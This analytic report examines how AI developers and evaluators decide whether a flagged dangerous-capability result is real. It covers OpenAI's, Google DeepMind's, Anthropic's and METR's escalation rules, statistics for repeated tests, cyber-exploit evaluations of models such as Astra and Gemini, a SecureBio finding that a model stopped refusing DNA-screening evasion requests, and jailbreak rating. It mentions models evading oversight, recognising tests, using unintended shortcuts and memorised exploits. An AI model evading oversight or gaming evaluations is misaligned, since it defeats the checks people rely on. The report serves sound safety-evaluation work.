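An analyst can also easily count the same uncertainty twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of this where doctors define a disease by the outcome that the treatment should prevent. If "real" means that the model gives uplift, M has to allow for the chance that nobody misuses it. But if "real" means that someone will cause harm with the model, p already includes that chance, and the analyst must not discount M for it again.

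### Two checks in a row

Many organisations require a finding to pass several reviewers, any of whom can stop it. At Target, the analysts in Bangalore passed the alert on to Minneapolis, where it went no further. If two checks are independent and a case must pass both, their sensitivities multiply. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) shows this for medical tests. Two checks that each confirm 90% of real cases together confirm 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Their false confirmation rates also multiply, so two checks with a rate of 2% each have a combined rate of 0.04%.

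The alternative is to escalate if either check confirms the case, as the CORTEX system does with its separate lines of inquiry. The pair then misses a real case only when both checks miss it, so it confirms 99% of real cases but also wrongly confirms almost 4% of false ones.

| Rule for escalating | Escalations from 10,000 alerts | Real alerts missed | Chance that a dismissed AI result is real |
|---|---|---|---|
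| One check confirms | 288 | 10 | 9% |
| Both of two checks confirm | 85 | 19 | 16% |
| Either of two checks confirms | 491 | 1 | 1% |

Requiring both confirmations spares the incident team about 200 escalations but almost doubles the number of missed attacks. It also makes dismissing an AI result riskier than with one check. Accepting either confirmation lowers that risk to 1.03%, still slightly above the threshold.

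These figures hold only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. Böttcher and colleagues point out that real test results are often correlated, and that manufacturers seldom report by how much. Without knowing the correlation, we can say only that requiring a positive result from both checks confirms between 80% and 90% of real cases, and that accepting a positive result from either confirms between 90% and 100%. A second check that makes the same mistakes as the first, like 3CX's repeat scan, adds almost no information.

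### Thirty tries without a success

A check on an AI model often consists of repeated attempts at a task. Suppose the model fails all 30 attempts. If its true success rate is r, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − r)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the success rate could still be almost 10%. Surgeons know a shortcut for this calculation, called the rule of three, which says that after n operations without a particular complication, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering et al. (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule as a reminder to colleagues who were reporting complication rates of zero. Srivastava (2026) uses the exact formula in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system. Under that formula, 29 tries without an occurrence are just enough to put the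 upper limit below 10%.

A success rate of 10% may be enough for an attacker who can recognise a success and try again. Ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success.

Larger tests can rule out lower failure rates. Kaur calculates that 520 harmless responses to 520 independent prompts put the upper limit on the rate of harmful output at 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that produces harmful output once in 100 prompts would pass such a test only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. A model with a rate of one in 1,000 would pass 59% of the time. Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks are informative about common failures but nearly useless for certifying that very rare ones are absent.

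All of this assumes that tries are independent, but tries on one model seldom are. Testers often write prompts as variations on a few templates, so a model that fails on one prompt tends to fail on similar ones. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of tries by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tries in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Thirty tries in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 count as about 16 independent tries, which raises the upper limit to roughly 17%. If an expert sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one try. If all 30 tries fail because the testers set up a tool wrongly, they also count as about one, and the upper limit after a single failure is 95%.

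Testers could measure s directly by running the same check on a model already known to have the capability. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often the test flags them. Testers also need f, because a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 85% of harmless ones does little to tell them apart.

### Missing a threshold as models improve

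A developer tests one model after another, so a capability missed this time may show up next time. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this process. They place danger on a single scale and give the tests a detection rate r(u) at each level u. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it is a lower bound on how dangerous the system is. If the threshold is at y* and the system has reached a higher level y, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

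exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

If the threshold is at 5 on a scale of 10 and the detection rate is a steady 0.5, the chance of still having missed the crossing when systems reach level 10 is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. If testers have few tests for the higher levels and the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance rises to about 40%. If the threshold itself is at a level with few tests, the chance can exceed 80%. Bova and colleagues chose their numbers purely for illustration, but under their formula only tests above the threshold help to detect a crossing. Tests below it are still useful because without them a developer would not know the threshold was near.

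The model leaves out false positives, so f is zero and every detection is real. It can show how badly testing might miss a danger, but not how much time to spend checking a warning. Bova and colleagues also could not fill in real values, because they found that detection rates are hard to infer from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI models.

They do name one way a second check can go wrong. People under a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then design further tests to justify the dismissal. Such tests would have a low s, so failing to confirm the danger would barely change the odds. If s were 0.1 and f were zero, an AI result that was 50% likely to be real before the test would still be 47% likely to be real after the test failed to confirm it.

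## How AI developers act on a flagged result

The policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set out who reviews a worrying result next, who decides what it means, and what the company does then. None contains anything like the 1% line in the worked example. The policies differ most in what happens when the second review is inconclusive.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, such a model would give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.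 A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, such as by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological agent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations" on every new leading model. These tests use proxy tasks to estimate whether the model has reached a threshold for a dangerous capability, and they are automated, which lets OpenAI repeat them for each of its frequent releases. For each test, staff set an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have the capability. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, give it the best tools available, and still treat the result as a lower bound on what users may later achieve.

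The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of company leaders. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not, or order a "deep dive". The deep dive is OpenAI's form of validation and may include red-teaming by experts, a laboratory study or tests by an outside organisation. The framework describes clearing a model without further action only when its scores stayed below the indicative thresholds. It does not specify how strong the evidence from a deep dive must be to overrule a score above an indicative threshold. The SAG may use its judgment, for example by giving less weight to a badly designed test. If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, staff start work on safeguards without waiting for a formal finding.

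OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the SAG. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms, so the members depend for their seats on the people whose release a warning might delay. The board can reverse a decision, which is the main check on this arrangement. It is also unclear who does the work below the SAG. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

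OpenAI went through most of this procedure in public with a model called Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments. The company immediately tightened security and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new rules. Testers then gathered more evidence. Astra had a perfect score on one benchmark, but they worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so they built a new test from more recent software flaws. Experts also had Astra attack well-protected software. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

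The second check took 25 days and confirmed the warning. OpenAI lost little by waiting because it had already acted. It is less clear whether the company followed its own rule about halting development. OpenAI held back a large training run until 28 August but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. That would be consistent with the framework if OpenAI had already specified safeguards for a Critical model, but it did not say in its announcements when it specified them.

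OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models became Critical. The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest. In a separate document on legal compliance, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach, and it applied the framework's definition of Critical in its September announcement. In August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover safeguards across training and release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, is a newer account of those safeguards.

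### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last revised in April. Its main capability thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, staff work out how a model could lead to severe harm and what minimum capabilities it would need. For example, a model reaches the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The baseline is a world without generative AI, so small gains over the previous model still count towards the total.

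"Early warning evaluations" test how close a model is to each critical capability level (CCL). Google sets the alert threshold slightly below the CCL because a model could otherwise reach the CCL between periodic full assessments. If progress speeds up, Google may run the tests more often or adjust the threshold.

When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google staff assess how close it is to the CCL and what risk it poses, consulting outside experts if needed. They then write a response plan, which usually adds safeguards against misuse and model theft. If they judge the risk acceptable and the CCL still distant, the plan may be to change the alert threshold, presumably by raising it. SOCs also retune rules that misfire, but Google has far fewer past cases to check a new threshold against. If it raises the threshold by mistake, the next model with the same score won't trigger an alert.

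If the assessment indicates that a model has reached a CCL, Google needs a safety case before general release. A safety case is a written argument, open to scrutiny, that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The "appropriate governance function" must accept it. The framework mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but does not name that body or its members, so outsiders know less about who decides at Google than at OpenAI.

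In April, Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that would be significant but not severe. TCLs have no alert thresholds. A model that reaches one needs an assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place, but no safety case. One TCL covers the same four kinds of weapon as the CCL above. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, which are a model's abilities to evade basic oversight and to learn and use details of its own situation.

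A model reaches the stealth TCL if those abilities are strong enough that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Doubt alone is therefore enough. The framework has no such rule for the other levels. It has instructions for staff when an assessment indicates that a model has or has not reached a level, but no general instruction for when an assessment indicates neither.

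### Anthropic

Anthropic has moved furthest from preset test scores. Early versions of its policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and the company committed to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place in time (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

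Anthropic's policy has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types. The other two concern AI systems that could carry out sabotage in important settings and AI that automates research. Anthropic says it cannot specify far in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore has no equivalent of an indicative or alert threshold, and staff have to recognise for themselves when a result is worrying.

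Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the evidence about the company's models' abilities and behaviour, weighed together with the safeguards in place, and discusses whether Anthropic believes it has crossed any thresholds. But if Anthropic decides that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater sabotage or research risks than any it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

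Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about releases. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve it too. Anthropic must get outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The reviewers may see everything except what Anthropic has legal reasons to withhold, and they publish their comments.

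The response to a crossed threshold depends on the risk. For known biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep filters and access controls at least as strong as its present ones. For sabotage, it promises mainly to describe the models' abilities, its monitoring and the remaining risk. It commits to delaying the most capable models if it has a clear lead over its competitors but cannot yet argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or if all its main competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. In other situations, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

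Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

### METR's template

The evaluation group METR drafted *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose systems are well behind the most capable ones. The developer first runs inexpensive benchmarks of general ability and of skills related to weapons, hacking and AI research. For each benchmark, the developer sets a warning score well below the scores of human experts and leading models. If a model reaches any of these warning scores, a designated person tells the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the company, and a fuller evaluation begins.

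In the fuller evaluation, testers look for tasks that any model with the dangerous capability could do, and check whether this model fails them. A failure counts only if it persists after a serious effort to help the model succeed, including training it for harmful tasks and giving it the most useful tools. If the model still cannot do something essential to making a weapon, testers have good evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability.

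A committee and an outside organisation review the results and decide which capabilities they can rule out. For each capability they cannot rule out, the developer must put the corresponding safeguards in place, or halt development and release until it can. The developer must also halt development if it has not confirmed, within four weeks of the start of the evaluation, that its security is strong enough for the model's abilities. The deadline stops the developer from using an unfinished investigation as a reason to carry on as before. METR warns that its measures for the fuller stage may not be adequate for companies building the most advanced models.

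### Who has to prove what

A security analyst usually needs evidence to escalate an alert. A first-tier analyst may refer one to a senior colleague because of doubt alone, but declaring an incident requires more than doubt. If the investigation finds nothing, the security team closes the alert and the business continues as usual.

Under METR's rule, a developer whose investigation finds nothing definite must still use extra safeguards or halt, and it needs evidence to lift either measure.

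Whether a developer requires evidence to escalate or evidence to stand down matters only when the evidence is unclear, as with the unconfirmed AI result in the worked example, which had a 9% chance of being real. A developer who required evidence to escalate would probably close that case, while one who required evidence to stand down would act on it. A "cannot rule out" rule therefore sets a very low threshold for escalation.

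Security analysts usually require evidence that an alert is real before they escalate it, but nothing about computer security forces them to. The AIDA triage system instead requires good grounds to dismiss an alert, and OpenAI applies an even stricter rule to alerts about its own models. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. According to OpenAI, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. OpenAI can have such a rule because it applies only to the highest-priority alerts. An average security operations center gets thousands of alerts a day and could not pause work for every one it failed to explain in half an hour.

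Requiring the developer to provide evidence before standing down also gives it a reason to build better tests, because it must keep paying for safeguards if a weak test finds nothing. If testers must instead provide evidence before escalating, the same weak test helps a company that wants to release its model. The developer loses this incentive once it has accepted the safeguards, because further evidence about the model's abilities would no longer change what it does.

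The uncertainty is then about whether the safeguards work. At OpenAI, the SAG recommends release if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Otherwise, it can ask for more tests or stronger protection. A developer gains little by assuming the worst about its model if it accepts weak evidence that its filters work. OpenAI also warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

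No one can follow a "cannot rule out" rule literally, because no number of failed attempts can prove that a model's success rate is zero. The rule needs a standard for how much doubt is acceptable. METR asks for "reasonably strong evidence" that the model lacks the capability, with a safety margin. That standard is vague, but people can argue about whether it has been met. OpenAI gave no standard in its 7 August announcement.

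### From scores to conclusions

Evaluation reports have also drawn broader criticism for listing scores and stating a conclusion, often without explaining how the scores led to it or what result would have changed it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, points out that the framework gives no details of the capability evaluations. OpenAI is supposed to set its indicative thresholds before testing, but the framework doesn't include them. Google's framework also gives no figures for its alert thresholds, which may depend on test scores, expert opinion and other information.

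Without the threshold, readers cannot tell whether a model passed easily or narrowly, or whether someone changed the threshold after seeing the score. This is a bigger problem when a developer clears a model than when it escalates, because the public may then have a dangerous model that the developer has reported as safe.

When Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance, in October 2024, it argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be overly cautious. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These are good reasons for developers not to write a passing score into a policy meant to last a year, but weaker reasons for omitting the passing score from a report on completed tests, or for not deciding the week before testing what result would count as alarming.

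METR's template is an example of fuller disclosure. For each dangerous capability, the developer publishes a score below which it is confident that the model lacks the capability, and the score it would expect from a model that has the capability. A result between the two calls for more investigation. Readers could check any new score against both numbers.

OpenAI's reports on Astra answer part of the criticism. *Path to Astra* quotes the definition of Critical, which a model can meet by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It then describes expert-led tests in which Astra did this to a browser and an operating system. Readers can compare this evidence with the definition and judge whether the tests cover "many" systems. The August announcement gave no scores and said only that performance was too strong for OpenAI to rule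 out the Critical level. OpenAI did not say in either publication what result would have allowed it to stand down. In Astra's system card, the safety document published at release, OpenAI (2026) later noted that it had updated some alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions, which helps readers avoid comparing scores from different tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a much fuller argument about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. It divides the case into eight numbered claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about. Four arguments support this claim, though Anthropic says two of them make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Readers who reject the conclusion can therefore say which step they think is wrong. The report also lists ways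 the assessment could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes, which gives readers some idea what evidence would weaken the argument.

Anthropic has also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company chose the more cautious rating because of uncertainty, as a developer would if it needed evidence to be reassured.

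The same 186-page report is less formal in its arguments about the other risks, automated research and chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. For automated research, though, the policy gives a rough idea of what would change the verdict. It counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly due to automation. Benzinga reports that Anthropic considers its research significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. The two measures are related but different, because doubling researchers' output need not double progress.

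Outsiders can check only some of this from the published text. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi, once sceptical of these reports, now welcomes them because the August one revealed alarming things that Anthropic did not have to disclose. His view assumes that the company has not left out the worst findings.

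## Results that can be reproduced: cyber skills and safeguard failures

Testers can check an AI model's cyber skills directly by having it attack a copy of real software and seeing whether it breaks in. This is closer to ordinary triage than any other test developers run.

### Why a successful attack is strong evidence

Checking a success usually takes little judgment. Testers often hide a secret string, called a flag, where only a successful attacker could read it, and a program checks whether the model retrieved it. The check therefore has a very low f, the share of false cases that it wrongly confirms. If f were zero, every confirmed case would be real, however unlikely it had seemed. Suppose only one flagged model in 100 has the skill and the check confirms half of those that do. With an f of 0.1%, a confirmed result still has an 83% chance of being real.

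f is never quite zero, though. The model may have memorised the attack, found a shortcut that the testers overlooked, or broken into a copy with weaker protection than the real product. OpenAI and Google ran into all of these problems, and much of their validation consisted of ruling them out.

### OpenAI's evidence on Astra

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or by planning and carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Hardened software has extra protections that make its flaws difficult to use. Most of the evidence on Astra that OpenAI published on 1 September concerns the ability to find and exploit flaws.

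One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model receives the flawed code, the fix and a short description of the bug, but no working attack. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps, and full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts lets it run commands it chooses. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried.

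A model can get a perfect score under a best-of-five rule without succeeding on every attempt. If each attempt had an independent 70% chance of working, the model would still get a perfect score about nine times in ten.

The more serious doubt was whether Astra had memorized the attacks from its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then broke in through a different known flaw that it had memorized.

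The fresh version of the test used 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, so memorised answers could not explain its results. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text. It also discovered two unreported flaws during the test and used them in its attacks. These discoveries are closer to the definition of Critical than the rest of the test, because a Critical model has to find flaws itself and ExploitBench normally points the model to them.

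OpenAI used other private material for the same purpose. SRE-Bench uses programs written privately for the benchmark to test whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges in at least one of four tries, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test on software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. All but one of those targets had flaws that were not publicly known.

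These were still prepared exercises, so OpenAI's security experts also tested Astra on widely used products. Human researchers normally guide an AI agent through such work, suggesting where to look and steering it away from dead ends, which makes it hard to tell whose skill produced the result. In this test, the experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its findings but could not give it ideas.

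After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a browser's protections and could run commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Without this check, OpenAI would have reported a success against a less protected browser than it thought. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

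Evidence from outside OpenAI is more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

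That fits poorly with OpenAI's conclusion. The difference might be due to the choice of targets or to computing time, since OpenAI let up to 64 helper agents work on each of its own targets for many hours. Still, the definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's clearest examples are one browser and one operating system. There is little doubt that Astra can do this kind of work, but how widely it can do so is less certain, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

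### Google's alert threshold

Google found that its models had crossed a warning line, then repeatedly judged that they had not yet reached the level the warning was for. Its most detailed account is in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025).

Google's older set of 50 cyber challenges includes 12 hard enough for an experienced professional. Each challenge tests one skill an attacker would need, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The model gets 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge, and Google counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models.

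The model solved 11 of the 12 challenges, two of them through shortcuts that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts and concluded that the shortcuts had made these two only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them properly. To be cautious, they counted both as solved. Excluding them would have given a score of nine out of 12.

The score put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold. Google had expected the older challenges to become too easy, so it had commissioned 13 harder ones that simulate whole attacks. The model has to break into one machine, explore the network and then break into another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 from start to finish. Google judged that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL), but kept its safeguards against cyber misuse in place.

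Zero out of 13 is good evidence that the model could not carry out such attacks reliably by itself. The strength of that evidence depends partly on the number of attempts. If a model fails ten independent attempts at a challenge, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. 200 failures would lower that limit to 1.5%.

A bigger difficulty is that the CCL concerns how much the model helps an attacker, who may be a person able to do some of the work. A model that gets through four of five stages fails the challenge, but it might save a human attacker most of the effort. Google expects AI to make attacks cheaper through "full or partial automation" of the key skills, and the 11 solved challenges are evidence of partial automation despite the 13 failures. Google's cyber experts made the final decision after considering all the results together, and outside testers also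 found that the model still struggled with hard tasks.

The verdict stayed the same through September 2026, but the testing behind it varied. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), a summary of the model's tests published in May, reports that the company relied mainly on its results for the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro. It ran extra cyber tests because previous models in the series had crossed the alert threshold, and found that the new model was below the CCL. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports the same procedure and result in July. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the company ran its evaluations on the next model in August and found that it had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that the company relied on the August results for its September model and concluded that the model was unlikely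 to have reached any level.

Relying on an older model's results saves work, but the assumption that little has changed can be hard to check. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49% on a test of long software engineering tasks, compared with 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the newer model excelled at coding and agentic work, yet found no material increase in the areas its safety framework covers. That may be right, since writing software is different from attacking it. But Gemini 3 Pro had failed on long, multi-step attacks, so better performance on long tasks is a reason to test again. Google DeepMind did run extra cyber tests, but it published only the conclusion and no scores.

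The alert threshold has also become less informative, because models have kept crossing it since Gemini 2.5 Pro first did in 2025. If a security team's rule raised an alert about every machine, the team would learn nothing from one more alert. Google's alerts are more useful than that because each has led to more testing or continued safeguards, but Google now relies almost entirely on the later tests to distinguish one model from the next.

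A verdict on a general model may not hold for a specialised one either. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) described 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version for security work that did much better than the ordinary 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash at finding serious flaws in complex software. The company also tested it on undisclosed Chrome flaws, which guards against leaked answers as OpenAI's fresh set does.

For its next generation of models, Google published a much longer assessment, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), with separate sections on the cyber CCL, elicitation and outside testing. Google also released the model differently, giving it first to a select group of trusted defenders, according to Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026). Kovacs also reported that Google credited Argon with finding a critical flaw in software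 used by hospitals worldwide. Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October, also for trusted defenders, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026) from The Culled Criterion, an outlet that uses AI to help write its news.

Limited access to a model doesn't show whether it is above or below the CCL. A developer might restrict a model below the threshold as a precaution, or release one above the threshold because the developer considers the safeguards adequate. A benchmark score isn't conclusive either. Google reported that Carbon, with its guardrails off, scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser software. OpenAI had found that the public grading program for an earlier version of that test could not always identify the cause of a flaw correctly, so it added an AI agent to check the answers.

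### Defenders, cost and access

A working exploit from a model, like a reproduced software flaw, does not show how much harm would follow. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers state which tools, skills and resources an attack would require and which attackers they have in mind, from novices to the most advanced groups.

OpenAI's experts measured whether Astra could defeat the protections built into a product, not whether a security operations center would have noticed the attack. Irregular's results suggest that defenders who watch for attacks make a large difference. On Irregular's set of 22 smaller challenges, Astra's average success rate was 100% in finding and exploiting flaws and in simulated network attacks, but only 52% in evasion. The evasion challenges may have been harder, but a model that breaks in easily and gets caught half the time is less dangerous to a well-defended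 company than its exploit scores suggest.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, practice networks that a model has to work its way through. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved one of the institute's complex ranges, and that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking exercises. A solved range is better evidence about real attacks than a single exploit, because the model has to link many steps. But it is good evidence about defended networks only if the range had defenders who could detect the model and shut it out.

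Reliability matters more in a live network intrusion than in exploit development. On Irregular's tests of longer operations, Astra completed nine of ten scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. In a laboratory, testers can reset the network and let the model try again. Two independent attempts, each with a 59% chance of success, would succeed at least once 83% of the time. An intruder in a live network may not get a second attempt, because the first failure can alert the defenders. Someone developing an exploit can practise on a private copy of the browser for weeks before using it.

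Cost affects how many people could do this. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text. This comparison shows that costs are falling, but not how much Astra would save a criminal who would otherwise hire a skilled hacker. Google tried to estimate savings of that kind when it set up its cyber assessment, though such estimates are rough. It studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost and how much of it AI might automate.

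Finally, a capability does little damage if dangerous people can't use it. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced security work, then extend it to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Astra's published score on the fresh browser flaws reflects that wider access, so an ordinary user should get less help, though how much less depends on whether the safeguards hold.

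A capability also can't be patched the way a software flaw can. OpenAI reported the flaws Astra found to the makers of the affected software, who can fix them. In vulnerability triage, that would close the case. But Astra can look for other flaws, and if someone stole the model or got around its restrictions, the fixes already made would be of little help.

### A safeguard that disappeared

Safeguard failures are easier to handle in the traditional way. Someone finds that a particular version of a model gives help it should refuse, the developer changes the model, and the finder tests it again. Because the failure is a property of the product, people can agree that it exists without first estimating what an attacker could do.

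SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a case. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received early access to the model on 26 October. OpenAI provided several versions, some with all the safeguards planned for release and another with its classifiers switched off. These classifiers are separate programs that watch for dangerous biology requests and block them. Without them, the model's training to refuse was the only protection, so SecureBio could test that training by itself.

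One of SecureBio's tests consists of requests for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request, even with the classifiers off, but the new one refused only 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and carried on helping. SecureBio considered this less risky than direct help, but warned that a user could still apply the advice to something harmful.

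SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions of the model on 6 November. With the classifiers off, they refused all the requests. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

In the versions with full safeguards, the classifiers had blocked every request throughout. They would therefore have kept ordinary users from reaching this failure even if OpenAI had released the early version, just as a shop that accepts photos only from its own staff keeps outsiders from reaching the photo library's flaw. SecureBio still treated the missing refusals as its most important finding, because someone might get past the classifiers and because a developer may switch them off for trusted users. Developers do loosen restrictions for some users. Google, for example, released Argon without guardrails to vetted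 defenders, although that programme was for cyber work.

The case also shows why a developer has to repeat old tests on new models. A safeguard that had worked in earlier models was almost entirely missing from this one, and a tester who assumed it had carried over would not have noticed. Security teams also repeat old tests after a software update, because an update can bring back a flaw that a previous one had fixed.

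A retest on the same benchmark confirms that the reported failure no longer occurs. It gives less assurance about similar requests that the benchmark doesn't contain, because a developer can train a model to refuse a familiar kind of request without making it more cautious in general. OpenAI tries to allow for this in some tests where AI models write attacks on its safeguards. Half the attacks in each of these tests come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use in training.

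### Rating jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input designed to get a model to give help that its safeguards should prevent. Testers find many jailbreaks, ranging from a trick that produces one mildly improper answer to a method that works on almost any request. Developers therefore have to decide which to fix first, as security teams do with software flaws.

AI developers do not yet have a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. OpenAI said in September that it was working with industry partners to define one, and that a round-the-clock team would investigate new findings in the meantime. Google's October report on Argon includes a section on how the company evaluates jailbreak severity.

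OpenAI's tests give some idea of what such a scale could measure. In one, an automated attacker converses with the model and adapts to its answers. The grade depends on whether the model's answer could meaningfully help someone cause harm, so a rude or evasive answer that contains nothing useful has little effect on the grade. The test also accounts for persistence. If the attacker has n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

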